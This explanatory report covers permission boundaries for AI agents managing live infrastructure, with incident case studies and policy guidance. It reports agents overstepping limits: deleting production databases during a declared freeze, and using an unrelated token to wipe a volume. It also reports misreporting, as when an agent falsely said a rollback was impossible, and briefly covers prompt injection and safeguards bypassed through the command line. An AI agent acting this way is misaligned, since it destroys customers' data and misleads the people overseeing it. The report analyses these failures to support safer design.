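# Safety rules and permission boundaries for AI agents that act on live systems

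## What does it mean to give an AI agent access to infrastructure under rules?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out with software tools. Many agents do nothing riskier than search the web or draft a report. Others manage infrastructure, meaning the servers, databases, networks and cloud accounts that an organisation's services run on. These agents hold credentials (keys, tokens or accounts that make a system accept a request), so they can restart a server or erase a database without a person carrying out each step.

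Large cloud companies now offer such agents. Microsoft has Azure SRE Agent, named after site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. Microsoft says the agent can restart services, add computing capacity, tighten security settings and run almost any Azure command that an engineer could. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has DevOps Agent. *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), a ready-made set of permissions from AWS, lets that agent change customers' systems once a human operator approves.

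An example from Microsoft shows why this access is attractive. At 3:47 in the morning, an alarm goes off because a live service is running short of memory. The agent finds that memory use has climbed to 94% over two hours, finds no recent change to the code, retrieves a record of a similar incident that a restart fixed, and proposes a restart. An engineer presses a button to approve it, and memory use falls to 42%. The same access could also let an agent take down a healthy service or ruin its settings, and accidents with live systems have already happened. Owners therefore write rules. A rulebook is all the rules that govern one agent, whether they are text for the model or checks in software. A rule's purpose is the outcome its writers say it exists to secure or prevent.

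### How a tool call changes a live system

A hypothetical small company has two sets of servers. Its staff try out changes on the staging servers, and its customers use the production servers. The company stores its data on volumes, which are virtual disks, and its AI agent has a tool called `delete_volume`.

A language model only produces text, so it cannot delete anything by itself. *How tool use works*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains how that text leads to an action. Developers first give the model a description of each tool, including its name and the arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request known as a tool call, such as the name `delete_volume` with the argument `staging-14`. An ordinary program outside the model reads the call and runs the operation. In the company's case, the program sends the cloud provider a request with a credential,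 and the provider checks the credential and deletes the volume. The program then returns the result to the model, and the process repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

The provider receives a well-formed request with a valid credential but none of the reasoning behind it, so it can't distinguish a deletion based on a misreading from one that an engineer planned carefully. Any judgement about whether the call is a good idea has to come earlier, from the model or from a policy gate, which is software outside the model that checks each tool call against the rules before it takes effect. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, its programming agent, the software enforces the permission rules, while instructions in the prompt affect only what the model tries to do. Writing "never touch production" into the prompt therefore influences the model but doesn't change what the credential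 permits.

### Credential, rules and task

An engineer tells an AI agent, "Storage is filling up. Clear out the old test data." The agent's credential works on every volume the company owns, but the rules require an engineer's approval for any change to production. The agent finds a volume named `test-import-old`, which fits the request except that it belongs to a production server.

The credential determines what the agent can do, which includes deleting this volume. The task is what the engineer asked for, and on a natural reading it includes the deletion too. The rules determine what the agent may do, and they forbid the deletion until an engineer approves it. An agent that deletes the volume without approval breaks the rules, even though it has a valid credential and is doing its task. The three can also differ in other ways. The agent could restart a staging server without breaking a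 rule, but nobody asked it to. If the company had issued a credential for staging only, the production deletion would fail even with an engineer's approval.

The engineer's general request to remove old test data is not approval for deleting a particular production volume. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines an approval as an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens what the agent may do. The survey also separates the tools an agent can invoke from the actions it has authority to take. An agent's permission scope is the set of actions, resources, arguments and times for which it is authorised. A long list of completed jobs is poor evidence that an agent obeys its rules because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, finishing a task does not prove that the agent stayed within its scope.

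Giving an agent a job title does not change its scope. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats technical capability, assigned role and authority as separate, and classifies role prompts as steering, not as an enforceable boundary. Telling a model that it is a cautious database administrator may well make it more cautious, but doesn't change its permissions.

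Microsoft builds a similar division into Azure SRE Agent. Permissions determine which resources the agent can reach, and a "run mode" determines whether it must ask before acting. Every action must satisfy both. In one example, the agent restarts a slow staging service immediately and reports afterwards. In the matching production example, it proposes the restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and waits for approval.

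### Allow, ask and deny rules

Most policy gates use three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets an action run, an ask rule holds it for a person to decide, and a deny rule refuses it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that security engineers still cite, called the ask rule a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access so that a person can judge whether the access is needed.

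When rules overlap, the order in which the system checks them determines which one applies. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. If a company denies every command that begins with `aws`, the agent cannot list files in AWS storage, even if an allow rule permits it. According to Microsoft, Azure SRE Agent also checks deny rules first, but it checks allow before ask. If one rule allows restarts and another requires confirmation for them, Claude Code prompts for confirmation, while Azure SRE Agent restarts immediately. Anyone who copies rules from one system to another needs to check the order in which they apply.

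A system also needs a default for calls that match no rule. Under default deny, it refuses whatever no rule permits. AWS denies every request unless a policy allows it, except requests by the account's root user, who has full access, and an explicit deny overrides an allow. Azure SRE Agent's tool rules instead allow by default, so a call runs if no rule matches it and no other setting marks it for approval. The agent's credential, however, follows default deny. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* explains that the agent acts through an account called a managed identity, which has no permissions if the customer assigns it no resources. Because one product can have different defaults at the credential and at the gate, a customer who has read about only one of them will misjudge what the agent can do.

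Saltzer and Schroeder base their case for default deny on what happens when the people writing the rules make mistakes, as they will in any large system. If they forget to permit something, the system refuses a legitimate request and somebody soon complains. If they forget to forbid something, the system allows it, and in normal use nobody may notice. In testing terms, the first mistake causes a needless block, which stops a harmless action, and the second can cause a miss, which lets a harmful action through. Default deny accepts more needless blocks in return for fewer misses, partly because needless blocks are much easier to find.

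### Least privilege, complete checking and failing closed

The same 1975 tutorial states the principle of least privilege: every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. The main benefit is that an accident can damage only what those privileges give access to. Organisations have mostly applied the principle by role. A database administrator, for example, holds administrator's rights all year, even on days spent reading reports, because nobody could reissue a person's access for every task.

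*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this excuse. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out a set of permissions when the work is assigned, and the agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it becomes. The second point is hard to fault, but the first depends on the software inferring the right permissions from the task. Zhou and Zhang explain that this is difficult because an agent often discovers which resources it needs only after it has started. The software may therefore block useful work by granting too little access, or bring back the old problem by granting too much.

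Complete checking, which Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation, means that the system checks every access to every object. They were sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. The warning still applies to AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written in 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a customer-support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses. Because the agent still relies on its stored authorisations, the attacker reaches account-management functions that should have required a fresh check each time.

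A permission check can itself fail, for example when a script crashes or the service that holds the rules does not respond. A gate fails closed if it then refuses the action, and fails open if it allows the action. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, list failing closed and least privilege among the established principles of permission systems. Failing closed applies when the gate could not complete its check, whereas default deny applies when no rule covers the call.

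Real products do not always choose the strict option. Azure SRE Agent lets customers attach "hooks", small checks of their own that run at set moments. Microsoft's *Agent hooks in Azure SRE Agent* lists "allow" as the default response to a hook error, and recommends keeping it unless the customer needs strict enforcement. Microsoft notes in its instructions that with the setting on "block", a crashed script blocks the tool's result. This hook runs after the tool has finished, so it can keep the output from the agent but cannot stop the command from taking effect.

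Failing closed can also prolong an outage. If the gate goes down too, an agent that could have restarted the service cannot act. The Australian directorate and its partners want agents in uncertain situations to stop and escalate to a human reviewer, which works only if a reviewer is available.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

Permission to make a change does not show whether a mistake can be repaired. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent or other actor must already have the power to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every change may meet only the first condition.

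An action that meets all three is reversible. Some actions fall between reversible and irreversible because someone can offset their effects but not erase them. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification, which the recipients will still have read. The paper classes clearing a draft text field as reversible and deleting account archives as irreversible.

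Restoring the old state can also do harm. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, putting back a saved copy of a file recovered its original contents but erased edits another person had made since. In another, deleting a database table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent touched it, but also deleted a row someone had added later.

To see how common the problem is, Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes. They placed 333 in the safest class, where read-only tools belong, and 115 in the class whose actions are hardest to recover from. When Sufi reviewed a sample of these draft labels with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched. In 67 of the 73 disagreements, Sufi moved the tool to a more severe class, so the count of hard-to-undo tools is more likely too low than too high.

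Reversibility is also only one part of risk. A company may restore everything after an hour's outage and still lose its customers, which is why the Australian directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact and likelihood as well as reversibility.

### The example rulebook

The invented company's agent looks after both staging and production, with six tools.

| Tool | What it does | Can anyone undo it? |
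|---|---|---|
| `list_volumes` | Lists the company's volumes | There is nothing to undo |
| `snapshot_volume` | Saves a copy of a volume as it stands at that moment | Yes, by deleting the copy |
| `delete_volume` | Erases a volume and the data on it | Only from a saved copy |
| `restart_service` | Stops a service and starts it again | No, though the interruption is usually short |
| `change_config` | Alters a setting | Usually, given a record of the old setting |
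| `page_engineer` | Sends an urgent alert to the engineer on duty | No, the engineer is now awake |

The company states three purposes:

- P1: No customer data is lost for good.
- P2: Service returns within 15 minutes of an outage.
- P3: Storage stays within budget.

To achieve them it writes six rules:

- R1: Make no change to production without an engineer's approval.
- R2: When the service is down, restart it within 15 minutes.
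- R3: Snapshot a volume before deleting it.
- R4: Create nothing new while storage is over 90% full.
- R5: When storage is over 90% full, delete staging volumes unused for 30 days.
- R6: Refuse any tool that no rule mentions.

R1 is an ask rule, R4 is a deny rule that applies only while storage is nearly full, and R6 is a form of default deny that applies to whole tools. R3 sets the order of two calls. R2 and R5 are duties, which allow, ask and deny do not cover. A policy gate can block a forbidden deletion, but when the agent fails to make a required restart, there is no call to block.

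Enforcing every rule perfectly at the gate does not fix a badly written rulebook. The rulebook may contain a contradiction, which is a situation where no available course of action satisfies all the rules that apply. It may also contain a gap, where an action complies with every rule but still defeats a purpose of the rules. Later sections describe faults in R1 to R6, even though these rules look sensible and a small company could easily adopt them after a short discussion.

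## What has gone wrong when agents acted on live systems?

Coding agents deleted the live databases of two small businesses, one in July 2025 and the other in April 2026. Both owners published detailed accounts, and in each case the company running the service confirmed the deletion. Both agents had written instructions that should have made them stop and ask.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. He spent nine days making an app for it on Replit, a service that turns plain-language requests into working software. According to SaaStr, the app's database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

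According to *Artificial intelligence*, an article on the German technology news site heise, the agent's instructions, in a file called `replit.md`, were to change nothing without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. Lemkin had also declared a "code and action freeze", during which nothing in production was to change. But the freeze was only a message to the model, and SaaStr says Replit's design gave users no way to enforce it.

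The agent also had more access than Lemkin realised. At the time, Replit used a single database for previews, testing and production, so an agent that could change test data could change live data too.

During the freeze, the agent deleted the data. When Lemkin questioned it, it said it had run the command `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. It also told him, falsely, that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's 19 July post reporting that the rollback had worked, and The Stack quotes Replit documentation that says rollbacks cover database changes. Lemkin got the data back. He told followers that the app was only a demo, though the records were real and the episode had cost him about 100 hours of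 work.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, which he called "unacceptable". He announced separate databases for development and production, a better rollback system, and a planning-only mode in which users can talk to the agent without risking their code (Fortune, 2025). Separate databases would have prevented this loss, but they don't enforce a freeze. On 20 July Lemkin tried again to freeze changes and, by his account, the agent broke the freeze within seconds. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode solves this problem.

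Lemkin's own account of his warnings varies by source. SaaStr says he warned the agent about the freeze eleven times in capital letters. The Register reports his remark about the eleven warnings after describing a different problem, a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened next:

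1. The agent found that a credential did not match, and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
2. It looked for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
3. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which turned out to hold the production database. The deletion took nine seconds.

Railway confirms the central facts in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by its employee Abdelwahab. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The token was valid, so Railway's system ran the request as it would for any other program.

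The agent's instructions included rules never to guess and never to run destructive "git commands" unless the user explicitly asked. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the second rule, read literally, does not cover cloud storage. Crane still counts the deletion as a violation, and most people would agree that it broke the spirit of the rule. But a policy gate that enforced the rule's exact wording would have allowed the deletion.

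PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane didn't know it could also delete volumes. He says that Railway's tokens have no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab partly disagrees, saying that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project or environment, but that this one covered the whole account and the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. As he describes them, though, neither of the narrower tokens separates permission to edit a domain from permission to delete a volume. The only option with finer permissions is meant for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

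Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote the post, which millions of people saw, before Railway recovered the data. Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site and used them to restore the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that the restoration took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in touch with Crane. By then Crane had waited more than 30 hours for an answer.

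Other customers can't count on the same recovery. Someone who had erased data with a command inside a database asked for similar help in a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The user was told that this was a very different scenario, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway keeps safeguards for that kind of event.

Railway's website already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. Railway has now extended the delay to those requests and to backups. It also promised to make it clearer what each token can do. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the accident.

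### What the agents said about their reasons

The companies' statements establish what the agents did, but the evidence about why is much weaker because it comes from the agents' replies to upset users afterward. A language model writes such a reply, like any other text, by continuing the conversation, which by then included an accusation.

Replit's agent said it had panicked, and when Lemkin asked it to rate the severity of its actions out of 100, it answered 95, Tom's Hardware reported. But it was wrong about whether anyone could restore the data, which was much easier to check. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

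The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, which is plausible because it was working in staging at the time. Crane calls the statement a confession and treats it as proof that the agent knew its rules and broke them. The statement shows that the agent could list the rules when asked, but not that the rules played any part in its decision. Abdelwahab also describes the agent's thinking as if it were known, though Railway's servers received only the request.

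### Disputed and smaller cases

The best-known case at a large company is disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a system that customers use, and that the tool had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which cites four people familiar with the matter and describes a 13-hour interruption in December 2025.

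Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the event affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. It also says the same problem could arise with any developer tool or with manual work, and calls the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

The two accounts of the permissions are similar. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and the newspaper reported that the tool had the same permissions as its operator and that nobody else had to approve the change. Amazon has since made a second person's review mandatory for production access. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have caused the same outage, but its reply doesn't address whether a person would have chosen to delete the environment.

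Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week of March 2026. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon replied that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and attributed it to an engineer's actions rather than faulty AI-written code.

In October 2026, TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* described the loss of an edited season of a reality series, *The Challenge*. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, denied an AI agent was responsible. According to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026), TV4 blames human error and a failed backup, and the premiere has been delayed until 2027 because everything must be edited again. On that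 evidence, the case is a reason to test backups, but little can be learned from it about agents.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, a community for machine-learning engineers, was using Claude Code to move a website onto the same infrastructure as another. He noticed that a file was missing. The file listed what Terraform, a program that creates and removes infrastructure, was managing. Grigorev supplied the file and expected the agent to repair the setup. Instead, The Blaze reports, the agent announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, and everything on the list was deleted. Grigorev accepts much of the blame and said he had been "overly reliant" on the agent.

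There was also an incident in July 2026 that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### A study of 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) identifies recurring problems in a larger collection of 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and a national database of security flaws (11). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

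Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated impact. The researchers first labelled 100 reports by hand to settle their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed the results.

They looked for causes in the model, in the user's review of its actions, and in the "harness", the program that carries out the model's tool calls. Many of the reported problems had several causes, so the counts overlap.

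| Source of the problem | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any of the three below | 168 |
| | Took an action that did not match the user's intent | 130 |
| | Did not follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| | Followed an attacker's instructions, hidden in a file or web page | 21 |
| Harness | Either of the two below | 218 |
| | A safeguard failed or did not fit the work | 147 |
| | A fixed policy was too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
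| User review | Either of the two below | 105 |
| | The user had switched on automatic approval | 80 |
| | The approval request did not make the effect clear | 31 |

Some of the model's errors were misunderstandings of the task. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. Other errors were mistakes in using a tool. An agent tried to delete a file named `~` and erased the user's home folder, because the command line treats `~` as shorthand for that folder.

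In 28 of the reports, the agent broke an instruction that was no longer in its context. When a session grows long, the harness condenses earlier text to make room and can drop an instruction. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone can't fix this.

The most common safeguard failure, in 77 reports, was a rule that covered one tool but not the command line. If the harness blocks the agent's file-reading tool from opening a file, the agent can often print the same file with a command. PocketOS had a similar weakness, because Railway gave people 48 hours to change their minds only if they acted through its website, which the agent didn't use.

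Strict policies also caused trouble when users disabled them. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The study also gives reason to be cautious about agents' own accounts. In reports that described the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21% apologised, and 11% gave a false account. In reports that covered recovery, 40% of users permanently lost some or all of what was affected, or faced irreversible harm such as a leaked password.

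These findings apply only partly to agents that manage infrastructure. The study covers agents working with files on a user's own machine, where the agent typically has all the user's privileges and there may be no backup. The high count for the harness also needs careful interpretation, because a report can count against both the model and the harness when the model makes a mistake and no safeguard catches it.

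### What failed in each case

The named accidents involve five kinds of failure, and the worst of them combine several.

| What failed | Where |
|---|---|
| No rule existed | Railway had no delay on deletions requested by programs; AWS did not require a second person's review for the production access in question |
| A rule existed only as text | Replit's freeze; PocketOS's instruction not to guess |
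| The credential was wider than its owner knew | PocketOS's domain token; Replit's shared database; the AWS engineer's role |
| The backup could be destroyed together with the data | PocketOS's volume and the backups stored on it |
| Nobody was asked | Replit and PocketOS; at AWS, according to the Financial Times, no second person |

Text rules get most of the attention because watching an agent break a rule and then recite it is shocking. The owners in these two cases had little else to rely on, though how well such rules hold in general is a question about enforcement.

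A credential with too many permissions is harder to notice. PocketOS's token worked for domain tasks, and using it for them didn't reveal that it could also erase a database. Saltzer and Schroeder's point about forgotten prohibitions applies here, because people don't report access they don't know they have.

Backups can give false assurance in the same way. In the example rulebook, R3 requires a snapshot before any deletion. If the company's provider stored snapshots on the same volume as the original data, as Railway did with its volume backups, the agent could follow R3 and still lose the data permanently by deleting the volume.

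Asking a person for approval would have helped only if the question was clear. The PocketOS request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and didn't mention production. Someone who expected routine staging work might well have approved it, even if they weren't tired from answering hundreds of such prompts.

In PocketOS's case, a token that covered only domains would have prevented the deletion, and a 48-hour delay or an accessible backup stored elsewhere would have made it a minor problem. At Replit, a separate production database would have protected the records. These measures work whether the agent misread its task, ignored a rule or didn't have the rule in its context, which helps when nobody can establish which of these happened. Replit and Railway both chose fixes of this kind.

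Software safeguards can fail too. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which an agent deleted files and shut down programs that were running after its user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". By his account, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves a plan.

### Why these reports give no accident rate

We can't calculate an accident rate from public reports, because they include only some of the accidents and not the number of occasions on which one could have happened. If agents had run a million sessions during the period that Zhong and colleagues studied, 158 harmful incidents would be about one in every 6,300 sessions, but with a billion sessions it would be about one in 6.3 million. The real number of accidents is also surely higher than 158, by an unknown amount.

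Reporting is voluntary. A developer who restores a lost folder a minute later has little reason to write about it, and a company may prefer to keep an outage quiet. Some victims never find out. In 8% of the reports that covered the user's awareness, the affected user remained unaware and a security researcher made the report. Incidents can also be overreported, because a dramatic story can spread before anyone checks it, as happened with *The Challenge*. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes another alarming loss as an allegation.

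For the same reasons, the reports can't be used to rank products. Claude Code appears in 97 of them and Cursor in 37, but Claude Code may have had more users, or users more inclined to file reports on GitHub. The 40% figure for permanent harm is probably too high for all accidents, because people are more likely to report a loss they couldn't repair.

Rising counts are just as hard to interpret. Chandler, in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which identified 698 cases of AI systems taking covert, deceptive or unrequested actions between October 2025 and March 2026. Chandler presents this as evidence that such cases are increasing. They may be, but the number of cases can grow even while each session becomes safer, if people use agents much more.

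Companies that log every change to their own systems are better able to calculate an error rate. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Outsiders could judge that claim only if Amazon published how many changes were made with and without AI, and how many of each went wrong.

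## What rules do governments and standards bodies recommend?

On 1 May 2026, a week after the PocketOS deletion, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Their main advice is never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Two other documents from the same spring share many of the agencies' rules but let agents do more. One is a proposal for agents that repair computer networks without asking first, and the other is a playbook for companies.

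### The six agencies' advice

The agencies describe five kinds of risk. One is privilege risk, which comes from giving an agent too much access. In one scenario, an organisation puts an agent in charge of purchasing and, for convenience, gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent's own account did everything. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone who lacks authority gets a trusted program to use its authority for them.

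Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the system, for example by checking permissions only at start-up. Behaviour risks arise when an agent acts unexpectedly or someone manipulates it. The agencies imagine an agent that installs security updates and can write to almost any file. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, even though the employee isn't in the group entitled to ask.

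Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, since one agent may accept another's error as fact. Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a decision and nobody can tell from their separate logs which one went wrong.

These categories overlap, so they are more useful as a checklist than for classifying accidents. The PocketOS deletion would fit at least three, since it involved a token with too many permissions, badly placed backups and a guess by the agent.

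From these risks the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners derive a long list of practices. The most concrete are these:

- Give each agent the minimum access its task requires, with credentials that expire when the job ends.
- Require a person's approval before any high-impact action. The examples include system resets and deleting critical records.
- Let system designers or operators decide which actions need approval, and never leave that decision to the agent.
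- Prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.
- Keep agents from writing to logs, and hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.
- Make agents stop and escalate when they are uncertain.
- Extend access and autonomy in stages, and reduce them after failures.

Without the rule about who decides on approval, an agent could judge for itself which actions were risky, and one that mistook a production volume for staging data would also conclude that it didn't need to ask. The rule about logs would have stopped the malicious employee in the agencies' own scenario.

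The advice to use agents only for low-risk work does not fit well with the rest of the guidance, because an agent limited to such work would hardly need rules about resetting systems or deleting critical records. The agencies probably expect many organisations to go further than they recommend, and want safeguards in place when that happens. They acknowledge at the outset that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026), which co-wrote the guidance, included the limit on access among the main recommendations in its announcement, but not the restriction to low-risk tasks.

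### A proposed rulebook for network repairs

*Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026) proposes rules for agents that repair routers, switches and similar devices without a person approving each repair. A program on the device detects something unusual and sends a description to a language model. The model, which has no access to the device, proposes a repair. A policy gate checks the proposal, and another program carries out the repair.

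The proposal covers thirteen areas.

| Area | Main rules |
|---|---|
| Human authority | An operator can stop the agent at once. The agent cannot change its own rules, and only monitors the device if it can't reach a person. |
| Avoiding harm | When unsure, do nothing and escalate. Save the device's state before a repair, check the result afterwards, and undo the repair if it didn't help. |
| Management access | Never touch the connections through which staff control the device. |
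| Minimum action | Choose the least disruptive repair and apply it to one target at a time. |
| Bounded autonomy | Stay within hourly and daily limits, and leave high-risk repairs to a person. |
| Transparency | Record every decision, including the full exchange with the model. |
| Reversibility | Prefer reversible repairs, and use irreversible ones only for the most severe problems. |
| Failing components | Make no repairs while any part of the agent's own system is out of order. |
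| Escalation | Hand unsolved problems to a person, and don't keep retrying the same repair. |
| The model's role | Treat the model's output as advice, and discard any action that is not on a fixed list. |
| Start-up | Leave repairs switched off until an operator changes two separate settings. |
| Absolute prohibitions | Never take any of ten listed actions, such as running arbitrary commands, whatever an operator says. |
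| Review | Have people review the rules before launch, after harmful incidents and at regular intervals. |

An agent that follows these rules can do fairly little on its own. It may make a repair only if the developer lists it as possible and the operator lists it as approved. By default, the agent may reset a connection between two routers or switch an interface off and on, but it needs approval to change the routing metrics that determine which way traffic flows. Smith and Pai also forbid repairs in which later steps depend on the outcome of earlier ones, such as diverting traffic, altering an interface and then sending the traffic back.

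Some of the rules are precise enough for software to enforce as written. The default limits are five repairs an hour overall, three a day per target, and one irreversible repair a day per target. Operators may raise these to 20, five and two. The agent must count repairs from its permanent log so that a restart doesn't reset the total, and if the gate can't read the log, it must assume that the agent has reached the limit. Smith and Pai give no evidence for these numbers, but even a rough limit can reduce the damage from a mistake. The invented company has no such limits, and R5 doesn't cap the number of staging volumes its agent may delete before somebody checks.

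Two of the proposed rules conflict if read literally. Before any repair, the agent must save enough information to return the target to its earlier condition, and it must not proceed if it can't save that information. But the rules on reversibility allow some irreversible repairs when a problem is critical, and the first rule would forbid all of them.

A working group might have caught this, but none has adopted the text. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF lists it as an individual draft with no publication stream. Internet-Drafts expire within six months. Smith and Pai's draft has two expiry dates, 29 August and 25 September 2026, and both have passed. There is no sign of a newer version or a successor.

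### The World Economic Forum's playbook

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, deals mostly with how an organisation decides what an agent may do. The Forum recommends writing an authorisation profile for each agent in each workflow. The profile records the agent's purpose, its permissions, the controls that enforce them, the test results and the people responsible. It also classifies actions as permitted, conditional or prohibited, which roughly matches allow, ask and deny rules.

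The organisation should first ask whether the job needs an agent. If people can write out every step in advance, ordinary automation is more predictable and easier to maintain. The six agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive, low-value process could be dropped.

The World Economic Forum recommends starting agents on tasks where errors are minor and reversible. An agent should receive more authority only when test results and its record in live use support the change. Each expansion needs new evidence and approval. When an organisation retires an agent, it should remove the agent's credentials and reassign its work.

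The Forum's rules also limit an agent called by another agent to actions that both have permission to take. This helps with the confused deputy problem, since an agent with few permissions can't get around its limits by asking a more powerful one for help.

The Forum is less strict than the agencies on approvals. It accepts that fixed software rules can replace a human check on consequential actions when there are too many for people to review carefully. But it doesn't let organisations rely solely on another AI system to protect a critical boundary.

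### Guidance from NIST, Singapore and for industrial equipment

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes security standards that organisations in many countries use, but it has no finished set of rules for AI agents. It began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reported that NIST was still gathering views from finance, health care and education that spring, and had released a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. In October, NIST published the second post in a blog series on the same subject, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

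NIST is also working on "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes one for single agents and one for groups of agents. NIST had not posted a draft of either as of 20 October. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, open for comment until 18 December. The classification is meant to give security specialists a shared vocabulary, and other bodies may later base rules on it.

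The term "super intelligence" in these titles includes ordinary AI agents, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

NIST's closest thing to a current set of rules is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which it wrote with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The three agencies wrote its ten practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say the practices may also suit organisations that deploy such agents. They recommend least privilege, instructions that clearly state the task's scope, and network access limited to an approved list where possible. They also tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, much as happened at PocketOS.

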